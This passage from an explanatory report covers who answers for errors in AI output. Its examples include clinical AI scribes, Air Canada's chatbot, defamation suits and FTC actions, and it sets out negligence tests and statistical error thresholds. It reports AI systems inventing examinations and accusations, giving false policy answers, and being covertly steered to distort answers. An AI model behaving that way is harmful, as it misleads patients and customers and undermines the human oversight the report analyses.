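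Clinicians vary greatly in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. At UC Davis Health, Taylor and colleagues found that individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words in their drafts on average. Among notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. Those notes may have been correct, so the lack of edits doesn't prove that nobody read them. Medical Economics (2026) nevertheless sees a risk in the pilot's good results, because people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

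In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health professionals who used generative AI for documentation said they verified about 70% of its content on average. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, while those who had seen errors checked more. The survey can't show whether people were careless or sensibly focused on the riskiest passages. If errors were spread evenly and people spotted every error in the parts they checked, they would catch about 70% of them.

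### The arithmetic of a catch rate

Suppose a hospital group produces 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year and 1% of them, or 1,000, contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 70% of those, 300 still get through. In general, the number of flawed notes that get through is the total number of notes, times the error rate, times the share of flawed notes that reviewers miss.

| Share of drafts with a serious error | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
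|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| 1% | 70% | 700 | 300 |
| 1% | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 350 | 150 |
| 0.5% | 40% | 200 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 100 | 400 |

When reviewers catch most errors, a modest fall in their catch rate can do a lot of damage. If the rate drops from 90% to 80%, they miss twice as many errors, and the number of harmful notes rises from 100 to 200 without any change in the software.

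A better tool can also leave patients no safer. If the vendor halves the error rate to 0.5% and reviewers keep catching 70% of errors, only 150 get through. But if the improvement makes reviewers relax and their catch rate falls to 40%, 300 get through, the same as before. If it falls to 20%, patients are worse off than before. Nobody has shown that catch rates fall this far in hospitals, but trust was linked to incomplete checking in the survey, so some fall is plausible.

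Reviewers also get less practice at catching errors as the tool improves. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day encounters about one a week. At 0.1%, the doctor encounters one every ten weeks and may forget in between what such errors look like.

Each serious error also takes longer to find as such errors become rarer. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that pace, 100,000 notes take 7,500 hours, or nearly 11 hours for each of the 700 serious errors caught. If only 0.1% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers still catch 70%, each error caught takes about 107 hours. A manager who bought the scribe to save time will find it hard to defend those hours, even though the remaining errors are just as dangerous to the patients affected.

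### Reasons to hold the reviewer responsible

Despite these problems, there are good arguments for making a person answerable, most obviously that people check more carefully when they have something to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A possible fine or suspension gives a professional a reason to make that effort. The report also notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, which fits the survey's finding that experts show less of it in their own work.

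The reviewer also sometimes knows things that nobody else does. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three AI scribes they audited recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. The doctor who made the call could spot this at once, but a specialist reading the record a year later probably couldn't, and neither could a regulator.

A named professional gives the injured person someone to complain to or sue. Patients and clients often don't know which company made the software, let alone why it went wrong. Without a responsible professional, the hospital could blame the vendor, which could in turn blame the hospital for misusing the product.

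Fines and public embarrassment haven't eliminated an error that a lawyer can find by looking up a case. The number of court cases involving this error is growing, but lawyers' use of AI has probably grown too, so the increase doesn't prove that these incentives fail.

### When the reviewer can't find the error

Holding a reviewer responsible is much less useful when the reviewer lacks the time or information to find the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and Elish argues that a human operator can end up protecting the technology and its makers in much the same way.

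Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that, in a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and spared the local lawyer. That seems fair, but it depended on the judge looking into who had had time to check the brief, which a rule that simply holds the signatory responsible does not take into account.

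Policies and training don't always help. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in a filing didn't exist, the lawyer deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct what the filing said about the cases. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but didn't fine the firm. The term "crumple zone", meaning a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, doesn't fit this lawyer, who had the knowledge and a second chance to check.

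How well these rules work depends largely on how hard the output is to check. A lawyer can definitively check a citation in a minute, so it is reasonable to require that every citation be correct, but a doctor may have to redo a whole diagnosis to check it properly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as checking gets harder, so a duty to review is likely to work worst on the difficult cases where doctors most want help.

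The EU AI Act addresses part of this problem for high-risk systems. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, and deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties could stop a hospital from giving the job to someone who isn't allowed to overrule the software. They don't specify how much time an overseer must have or how many errors they must catch.

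Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in a 2022 article on government algorithms that people often can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies make flawed tools look acceptable. Green proposed that an agency should have to show that human oversight works before using it to justify an algorithm. The burden would then fall on the organisation that decides how many notes a doctor signs in an hour, as well as on the doctor. A hospital could test this by planting known errors in practice notes and counting how many its clinicians find. Neither the Cures Act nor Formal Opinion 512 requires anyone to measure whether human oversight works.

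## How courts and consumer law judge AI errors after the fact

When a patient sues a hospital for negligence over an error in an AI scribe's note, the court asks whether the hospital took reasonable care. That test is as vague as the "appropriate level of accuracy" in the EU AI Act. Courts make it clearer one case at a time, by deciding whether the defendant should have taken a particular precaution.

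### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best-known test for this comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

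Hand compared the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it could be expected to prevent (B < PL).

Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to copy account numbers from scanned letters. One letter in 500 leads to a misdirected payment, which costs the customer $5,000. A clerk can check the number for $2 a letter and will catch half of the errors. The check cuts the chance of a loss from 0.2% to 0.1%, which prevents $5 of expected loss per letter (0.001 × $5,000). Skipping a $2 check that prevents $5 of expected loss is careless. The bank can then apply the same test to a second and a third clerk, assuming that each catches half of the remaining errors.

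| Check | Cost per letter | Chance of a loss before and after | Expected loss prevented | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk | $2 | 0.2% to 0.1% | $5.00 | Yes |
| Second clerk | $2 | 0.1% to 0.05% | $2.50 | Yes |
| Third clerk | $2 | 0.05% to 0.025% | $1.25 | No |

A bank that stops after two clerks has taken reasonable care, so customers who suffer a loss from the one letter in 2,000 that still causes one would lose a negligence claim. The bank can also use this arithmetic to decide when to use the tool without a clerk. If the tool's error rate fell below 0.08%, even the first check would cost more than it saved.

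Hand put no figures into the formula. He decided only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was a good excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he conceded that courts can seldom measure the formula's quantities.

An organisation that uses AI can often estimate the error rate from a sample, and it knows what its reviewers cost. The size of the loss is harder to estimate, especially when the error is a missed diagnosis. Judges and jurors also look at the organisation's decisions with hindsight, and people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand.

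### Why common practice is only a partial defence

A hospital that never tests its AI scribe might reply that hardly any hospital does. Hand had already dealt with a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928 two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. A radio weather report would have warned the crews to seek shelter, as four other tows did, but the tugs' owner hadn't supplied radios and the crews' private sets were broken. Only one company on that coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios.

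Judge Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what it should have done. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the possible loss was large.

Later courts have applied this to written standards too, and in 2013 a US federal appeals court repeated that formal industry standards don't settle whether a defendant was negligent. Courts still treat common practice as evidence, though, and another appeals court warned in 1996 against finding without good reason that a whole trade has lagged. In medicine, many courts give professional custom more weight than Hand gave the tug owners' custom. A famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's supreme court held eye doctors negligent for not giving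 a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young.

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, safety standards that some organisations set for themselves can affect others that haven't adopted them. If a few hospitals start comparing a monthly sample of AI scribe notes with recordings, and find that this is cheap and catches serious errors, an injured patient's lawyer can use their example against a hospital that doesn't. A voluntary practice can in this way become part of the legal duty of care, but it takes a lawsuit, and hospitals that foresee this effect may prefer that no hospital starts the practice.

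### Air Canada's chatbot

The most cited decision about a deployer's AI concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

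In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. He found that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another.

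Rivers considered whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and found that it hadn't. That test is narrower than the rule companies sometimes take from the decision, that they must pay for every chatbot error. The airline had offered no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision mentions no testing or error rate. A company that could show regular tests and one wrong answer in 10,000 might have won. Business Law Today also points out that a tribunal decision isn't a court ruling, so it has less authority than its fame suggests.

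Air Canada admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. A customer who relied on the same answer a month later would have had a stronger case than Moffatt, because by then the airline knew the answer was false and could have corrected it with little effort.

### Court decisions since Moffatt

Warning users that an AI product can make mistakes may reduce a company's liability for them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon discovered the mistake. Walters also had no evidence that a reasonable company would have taken precautions OpenAI hadn't.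 The judge rejected the argument that releasing a tool known to make mistakes is careless in itself, because it would make developers liable however careful they had been.

The Georgia ruling makes sense for a journalist who knew to check. Extending it to people who have no way of checking would be troubling, because a general warning costs a company far less than an accurate product. A Hamburg court was less forgiving in September 2025, when it ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order.

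The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over criminal accusations that its AI tools had invented. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability*, Google argued that it had labelled the tools as experimental, that users had triggered the statements with their own queries, and that Starbuck couldn't name anyone who believed them. Credit bureaus, which compile reports on people's debts, made similar arguments before 1970, when the US Congress passed a law requiring them to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", disclose their sources and reinvestigate entries that people dispute.

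The Regulatory Review recommends a similar law for AI and says that the credit industry adapted without the disruption critics had predicted. The law has been less successful at producing accurate reports. A 2013 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that about one person in five had at least one credit report with an error that a bureau corrected after a complaint. The law requires bureaus to have procedures aimed at "maximum possible accuracy", but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

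Juries can award far more than the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction. Jurors put two thirds of the blame on the driver and one third on Tesla. The verdict is a counterexample to the worry that a human operator will take all the blame for an automated system. But jurors don't give written reasons, so other carmakers can't tell from the verdict which warning or design change would have been enough to avoid liability.

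### Strict liability for defective software

The customers who lost money after the bank's second check had no negligence claim, because the bank had been careful. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The EU has had such a rule for ordinary products since 1985. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

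A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, safety rules and the effect of anything it learns after sale.

For AI, this definition again raises the question of how many errors are acceptable. Suppose a melanoma detector misses a patient's cancer. Every detector misses some, and if the provider declared that this one finds 90% of melanomas, a single miss doesn't show that it is defective. The patient would have a better case with evidence that it finds only 60% in people with dark skin. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a group of devices has a potential defect, a court can treat every device in the group as defective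 without proof that the patient's device had the fault. A patient's lawyer could make the same argument if one version of a detector had an abnormally high miss rate.

Patients rarely have such figures, so the directive helps them prove their case. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

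A patient could argue that a detector broke the AI Act's accuracy requirement and so must be presumed defective, but that requirement has been postponed until August 2028 for AI medical devices. Until then, the patient has to rely on other safety law, such as the EU's medical device rules.

Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, which for an AI product is usually the provider. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this could include the developer of a language model used in someone else's product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. A hospital that only uses a scribe is not liable under the directive, though it can still face a negligence claim. The hospital takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control, sells it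 under its own name or builds a tool for its own use.

In most countries, manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the defect came from an update they controlled, or from their failure to supply a safety update, they can't escape liability merely because it appeared after sale. This suits AI products better than the old rules, under which liability depended mainly on the product's condition when the manufacturer put it into circulation.

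The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would not help someone who lost only money, as Moffatt did, or a job applicant whom a CV-screening tool wrongly rejected. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) criticised the EU's liability proposals for concentrating on material harm and neglecting bias, hallucinations and financial losses from faulty AI. The criticism is fair for most office uses of AI, where a wrong answer tends to lose people money or opportunities, but weaker for medical products, where an invented symptom can lead to the wrong treatment and cause an injury the directive covers.

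Even then, the maker of an AI scribe may argue that its program worked properly and the harm came from information. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed dangerous advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A scribe differs from a newspaper because the software itself generates the mistake, but lawyers will probably contest this distinction.

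### When a company advertises its accuracy

Consumer law can hold a seller to a precise figure that it has advertised. Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. According to *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's analysis of the settlement, the model's developers had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

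The FTC finalised the settlement that August by three votes to none. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order and report on its compliance. Each breach can cost the company up to $53,088. The proposed terms also required it to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, which would let customers judge the claim themselves.

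The order sets no minimum accuracy for the detector. Workado could lawfully sell the same tool if it were honestly labelled as 53% accurate, although few people would buy it. A hospital can still benefit from persuading its scribe vendor to publish an error rate, because the FTC could then hold the vendor to it. But the rule may encourage cautious vendors to publish no figures.

What counts as adequate evidence is still uncertain. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects that companies will need to provide information about how they trained and tested the model. The Workado case supports this, because a test on academic essays would have shown little about how well the model worked on marketing copy.

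### The proposal on "suppressed accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to propose applying the ban on deception to how companies design AI systems. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) starts from the idea that people expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers unless its maker tells them otherwise. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the FTC cited one AI developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI output without further checking.

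Under the proposal, a company probably deceives its customers if it secretly steers the system towards some other goal, for instance by training it to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. The FTC would apply this even to a company that changes its system's output to comply with a state law, and it named Colorado's AI law as an example. It believes federal law overrides a state law that forces companies to deceive customers.

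The proposal does not cover ordinary mistakes. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology. If two chatbots gave the same false answer, one by design and the other by mistake, the proposal would therefore cover only the first. The developer of a tool that is wrong a third of the time because of poor engineering would face less risk under this policy than the developer of a much better tool with an undisclosed bias.

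Companies could avoid the problem by disclosing their other goals clearly and prominently. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and Steptoe notes that the FTC gave little guidance on what would be.

Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because officials would have to judge which AI answers are accurate enough. They compared it to an agency ordering newspapers to print a disclaimer if their editorial views affected their reporting. They also warned that a later FTC could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

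The groups object on technical grounds that a language model has no neutral, "unaltered" state for a developer to depart from. Developers have to train a model to prefer some answers to others before it is useful, and every such choice reflects a judgement. The groups accept that accuracy is easy to understand for a diagnostic program with known correct answers, but consider it incoherent as a measure of a language model's overall behaviour.

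This is a persuasive argument against any general test of a chatbot's objectivity, but a weaker one against a rule on narrow, provable deception. If a company secretly trained a health chatbot to recommend a sponsor's drug, nobody would need a theory of neutral models to see that it had misled its users. But the FTC could pursue that case under its existing powers, which makes the broader statement harder to justify.

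Consumer Federation of America (2026) called the proposal an attempt to expand the FTC's authority beyond what Congress had granted. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a public comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, credited the FTC for criticising state laws but raised concerns about federal regulators deciding what makes a model "accurate". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the FTC published its statement almost four months late, after Colorado had replaced its original law.

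Comments closed on 31 July. The federal government's official register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have made it final by early December 2026. According to BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, so even if the FTC finalised this one, a court would still have to agree that the conduct was deceptive.

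### Why most errors never reach a judgment

AI products change faster than courts can rule on them. The tribunal decided Moffatt's simple claim without an oral hearing, but its decision still came 15 months after the booking. The Miami verdict came more than six years after the crash. A vendor may replace the model behind its scribe several times in that period, so a ruling on the old version may be little help to a hospital choosing a product today.

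Proof is often the bigger obstacle. A patient must first discover that a note is wrong, then show that the mistake changed their treatment and that the treatment caused the harm. If the hospital has deleted the recording, there may be no way to establish what the patient said. If the vendor doesn't identify its versions, an expert may be unable to reproduce the error. Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot. Rivers also held the airline's missing evidence against it, and accepted Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare because Air Canada had offered no other.

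Many errors also cost each person too little to justify a claim. Few customers would spend 15 months pursuing $650. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a wrong answer that costs 1,000 customers $650 each, and ten of them sue and win. The airline pays $6,500 for $650,000 of losses. Under the Hand formula, it should spend up to $650,000 to prevent the error, but if it considers only its own liability, it will spend no more than $6,500. Class actions and agencies such as the FTC can narrow this gap, while insurance can make a company less sensitive to its liability.

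The strongest cases often end in settlements, which compensate the claimant but set no rule for other companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with claims that Character.AI, a chatbot app, was a defectively designed product that had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In January 2026 the app's maker and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or what a safer one would have looked like. Meta also settled Starbuck's lawsuit over false statements by its AI in August 2025.

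### How a company's own standard can count for or against it

An organisation's own output standard may become evidence in a future trial. American courts generally let jurors see a defendant's internal rules but don't treat them as the legal test. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that they could treat the store's safety manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself considered ordinary care. Indiana's supreme court ordered a new trial, holding that the test is what a reasonable person would do and that a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires. If a company's own rules set the legal test, it could reduce its legal risk by having low standards or none.

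This protection is only partial. Suppose a hospital decides to suspend its AI scribe if more than one note in 100 contains a serious error. A monthly sample finds three in 100, managers keep using the tool because the waiting list is long, and a patient is harmed by a wrong dose. Breaking its own rule doesn't automatically make the hospital negligent, but the patient's lawyer can prove that the hospital knew the error rate, had considered it unacceptable and had planned to suspend the tool. Without the standard and the sample, the lawyer might need years and an expensive expert to prove that.

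Writing down the reasons for a threshold carries its own risk. The economist W. Kip Viscusi reported in 2000 that mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Putting a higher value on each life, which should lead a company to take more precautions, increased the awards. So doing the calculation that the Hand formula calls for can make a company look callous to a jury.

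Keeping a policy vague and measuring as little as possible, as lawyers may therefore advise, is a poor strategy if the danger is obvious. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* lost although it had no radio policy to break, and Air Canada lost without any test results for Moffatt to use against it. A company that has measured nothing also has no evidence to show a court that it was careful. In *Walters*, the judge gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users.

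Legislators can reduce the legal risk of measuring errors honestly. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send safety analyses to approved outside organisations and keeps much of that material out of lawsuits. Hospitals can then study their mistakes more openly, but injured patients lose some of the best evidence of what went wrong. For AI scribes, a compromise might protect discussion of individual errors but let courts see the measured error rate and the hospital's response.

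A standard helps an organisation most in court when the organisation has followed it. The hospital that found three serious errors in 100 notes would be in a far better position if it had restricted the scribe to simple visits that week, recorded why, and tested it again before returning it to normal use. A patient injured before the sample could still sue, but the hospital could show that it was checking for errors and acted when it found them.

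## How a deployer sets and enforces its own output standard

Suppose a clinic whose doctors write 2,000 consultation notes a month wants to use an AI scribe. No regulator has set a limit on errors in the drafts, so the clinic has to choose one, test the scribe against it and give somebody the power to switch the scribe off if it fails. The clinic's figures are invented unless a named study supplies them.

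The best-known official help is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. NIST published it in January 2023 and is now revising it. Its four core functions are govern (assign responsibility), map (understand the use and its risks), measure (test and monitor) and manage (decide, respond and stop). NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as suitable for any sector and any use, so it contains nothing specific to clinical notes. The table matches outcomes from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) to the decisions the clinic still has to make.

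| Step | What NIST asks for | What the clinic has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | A documented purpose, setting and scope | Which visits the scribe may cover |
| Sort the errors | An account of what errors could cost | Which errors count as serious |
| Set the threshold | A documented risk tolerance | The highest acceptable rate of serious errors |
| Test | Evidence from conditions similar to real use | How many notes, which patients and which reviewers |
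| Decide | A determination whether to go ahead | Who decides, and what result is good enough |
| Monitor and stop | Monitoring, and a way to deactivate the system | How often to sample, and what result stops use |

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that, where no guidelines exist, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. *Statistical accuracy*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives more practical advice. It tells organisations to write target accuracy rates and error tolerances into the test plan, and to have senior managers sign off the results. It doesn't name a figure either, and the ICO is reviewing it after a change in the law.

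### Defining the use and the serious errors

The clinic starts by writing down what the scribe is for. "Drafting notes of face-to-face visits with adults, in English, for the treating doctor to check" is specific enough to test, unlike "supporting clinical documentation". The specific description excludes telephone consultations. Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited invented physical examinations for telephone consultations.

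It also leaves out visits with an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test of two scribes on simulated visits in which the interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the ten errors that affected what the patient had said, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. Doctors who write their own notes rely on the interpreter too and would also repeat some of these errors, so the clinic should compare the scribe's notes with doctors' own notes of similar visits before allowing the scribe at interpreted visits.

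Next the clinic has to separate serious errors from cosmetic ones. It could borrow the 0-to-5 harm scale from UC Davis and call levels 4 and 5 serious. In examples given by Taylor and colleagues, recording an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram (a different heart test) was a 2, wrongly stating that a patient took methadone was a 3, and adding an instruction to start aspirin that the doctor never gave was a 4. Many doctors would consider the methadone error serious. The physicians rated 23 errors at level 4 or 5 and another 36 at level 3, so counting level 3 as serious would have raised the number of serious errors to 59.

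Written criteria make these ratings more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to their audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues had AI models grade the importance of details from consultations. Without written criteria, two models reached a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written criteria, two models reached 0.66, although this was a different pair grading a larger set of details. Two clinicians later applied the same criteria to errors from the audit, matching the existing grade in 25 of 32 cases and never differing by more than one grade.

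The clinic therefore lists the errors it treats as serious: a wrong drug, dose or allergy, an invented or omitted diagnosis, and a missing instruction to seek urgent care. It counts all other errors separately and sets a looser limit for them.

### Measuring the doctors' own notes

The clinic can't tell whether an AI scribe would make its records worse until it knows how good they are now. NIST notes that AI meant to assist or replace people needs this kind of human baseline, but that the baseline is hard to establish systematically because AI performs tasks differently than people do.

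Doctors' notes are far from perfect. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. In the companion study, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The comparison was demanding, because a good short note leaves out much of what people said. The clinic also can't compare these figures with the failure rate for AI notes in the earlier audit, because that audit counted differently.

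The clinic also can't assume that an AI scribe will do better. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison of 11 AI scribe products with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from AI, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality.

The most useful baseline comes from the clinic's own visits. The ICO suggests running a new system in "ghost mode". A scribe would draft notes in the background, without adding them to the record, while doctors write theirs as usual. Reviewers then check both notes against a recording of the visit, using the same criteria and without knowing which one the scribe wrote. The clinic needs patients' agreement to keep the recordings. Doctors who know about the study may also write more carefully than usual, which would make the baseline look too good.

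The same error rate can also carry different risks. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". A doctor will probably notice that, but may miss a plausible wrong dose. So the clinic also needs to measure what share of errors its doctors catch, using practice drafts with planted errors.

### Choosing the threshold

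Suppose 0.5% of the doctors' own notes contain a serious error, and the doctors catch half of the serious errors planted in AI drafts. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, about 0.5% of the signed notes will too, the same rate as before. The clinic's limit is therefore 1% of drafts, which is the baseline rate divided by the share of errors that doctors miss (0.5% ÷ 0.5). If the doctors caught only a fifth of the errors, the limit would fall to about 0.6% (0.5% ÷ 0.8).

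The clinic could accept more errors in return for the time the scribe saves. Suppose the scribe saves $4 of a doctor's time per note, and the clinic values the average harm from an uncaught serious error at $2,000. The saving would then offset one additional error in every 500 notes, or 0.2 percentage points. The clinic could allow serious errors in up to 0.7% of signed notes, and so in up to 1.4% of drafts. On 24,000 notes a year, that would mean 48 more patients with a serious error in their records. Those patients would bear the harm while the clinic kept the savings, so this clinic keeps its limit at 1% of drafts. A clinic that prescribes chemotherapy, where a wrong dose is more likely to kill, should set a stricter limit.

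Yoo (2026) argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that standards should compare AI's risks with those of the real alternatives rather than with zero risk. This is sensible because refusing every imperfect AI scribe would leave patients with imperfect notes written by tired doctors. But a clinic whose notes are already terrible could use this comparison to justify a scribe that is just as bad. A fixed upper limit on risk prevents this because it applies however bad the clinic's existing notes are.

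The clinic can also compare the AI scribe with alternatives other than its doctors' current notes. NIST asks organisations to consider workable options that don't use AI, which for a clinic include dictation, a human scribe and longer appointments. The clinic can compare rival AI scribes too. If one costs the same as another and makes half as many serious errors, the clinic has little reason to buy the worse one, even if both meet its standard.

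### Why the test needs 300 clean notes

The clinic now wants good evidence that fewer than 1% of drafts contain a serious error. It can only check a sample, and a sample of a bad scribe's drafts may contain few serious errors by chance.

A scribe that makes a serious error in exactly 1% of its drafts would narrowly fail the standard. Each draft has a 99% chance of being free of serious errors, so the chance that two in a row are clean is about 98% (0.99 × 0.99). For 100 drafts it is 37%, and for 300 it is 4.9%. If the clinic checks 100 drafts and finds no serious errors, it has learned little, because this failing scribe would do equally well more than a third of the time. Finding none in 300 is stronger evidence, because the same scribe would do that well less than one time in 20.

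Showing with 95% confidence that a scribe's error rate is below 1% means that a scribe with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the scribe's error rate is below 1%.

The upper confidence bound is the highest true error rate compatible with a test result at the chosen level of confidence. When reviewers find no errors, the 95% bound is about three divided by the number of notes they checked (the rule of three). With no errors in 300 notes, the bound is about 1%, and with none in 1,000, it is about 0.3%.

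A scribe that makes a few serious errors can still pass, but only in a larger sample.

| Serious errors found | Notes needed to show a rate below 1% | Error rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | 0% |
| 1 | About 475 | 0.21% |
| 2 | About 630 | 0.32% |
| 3 | About 775 | 0.39% |
| 5 | About 1,050 | 0.48% |

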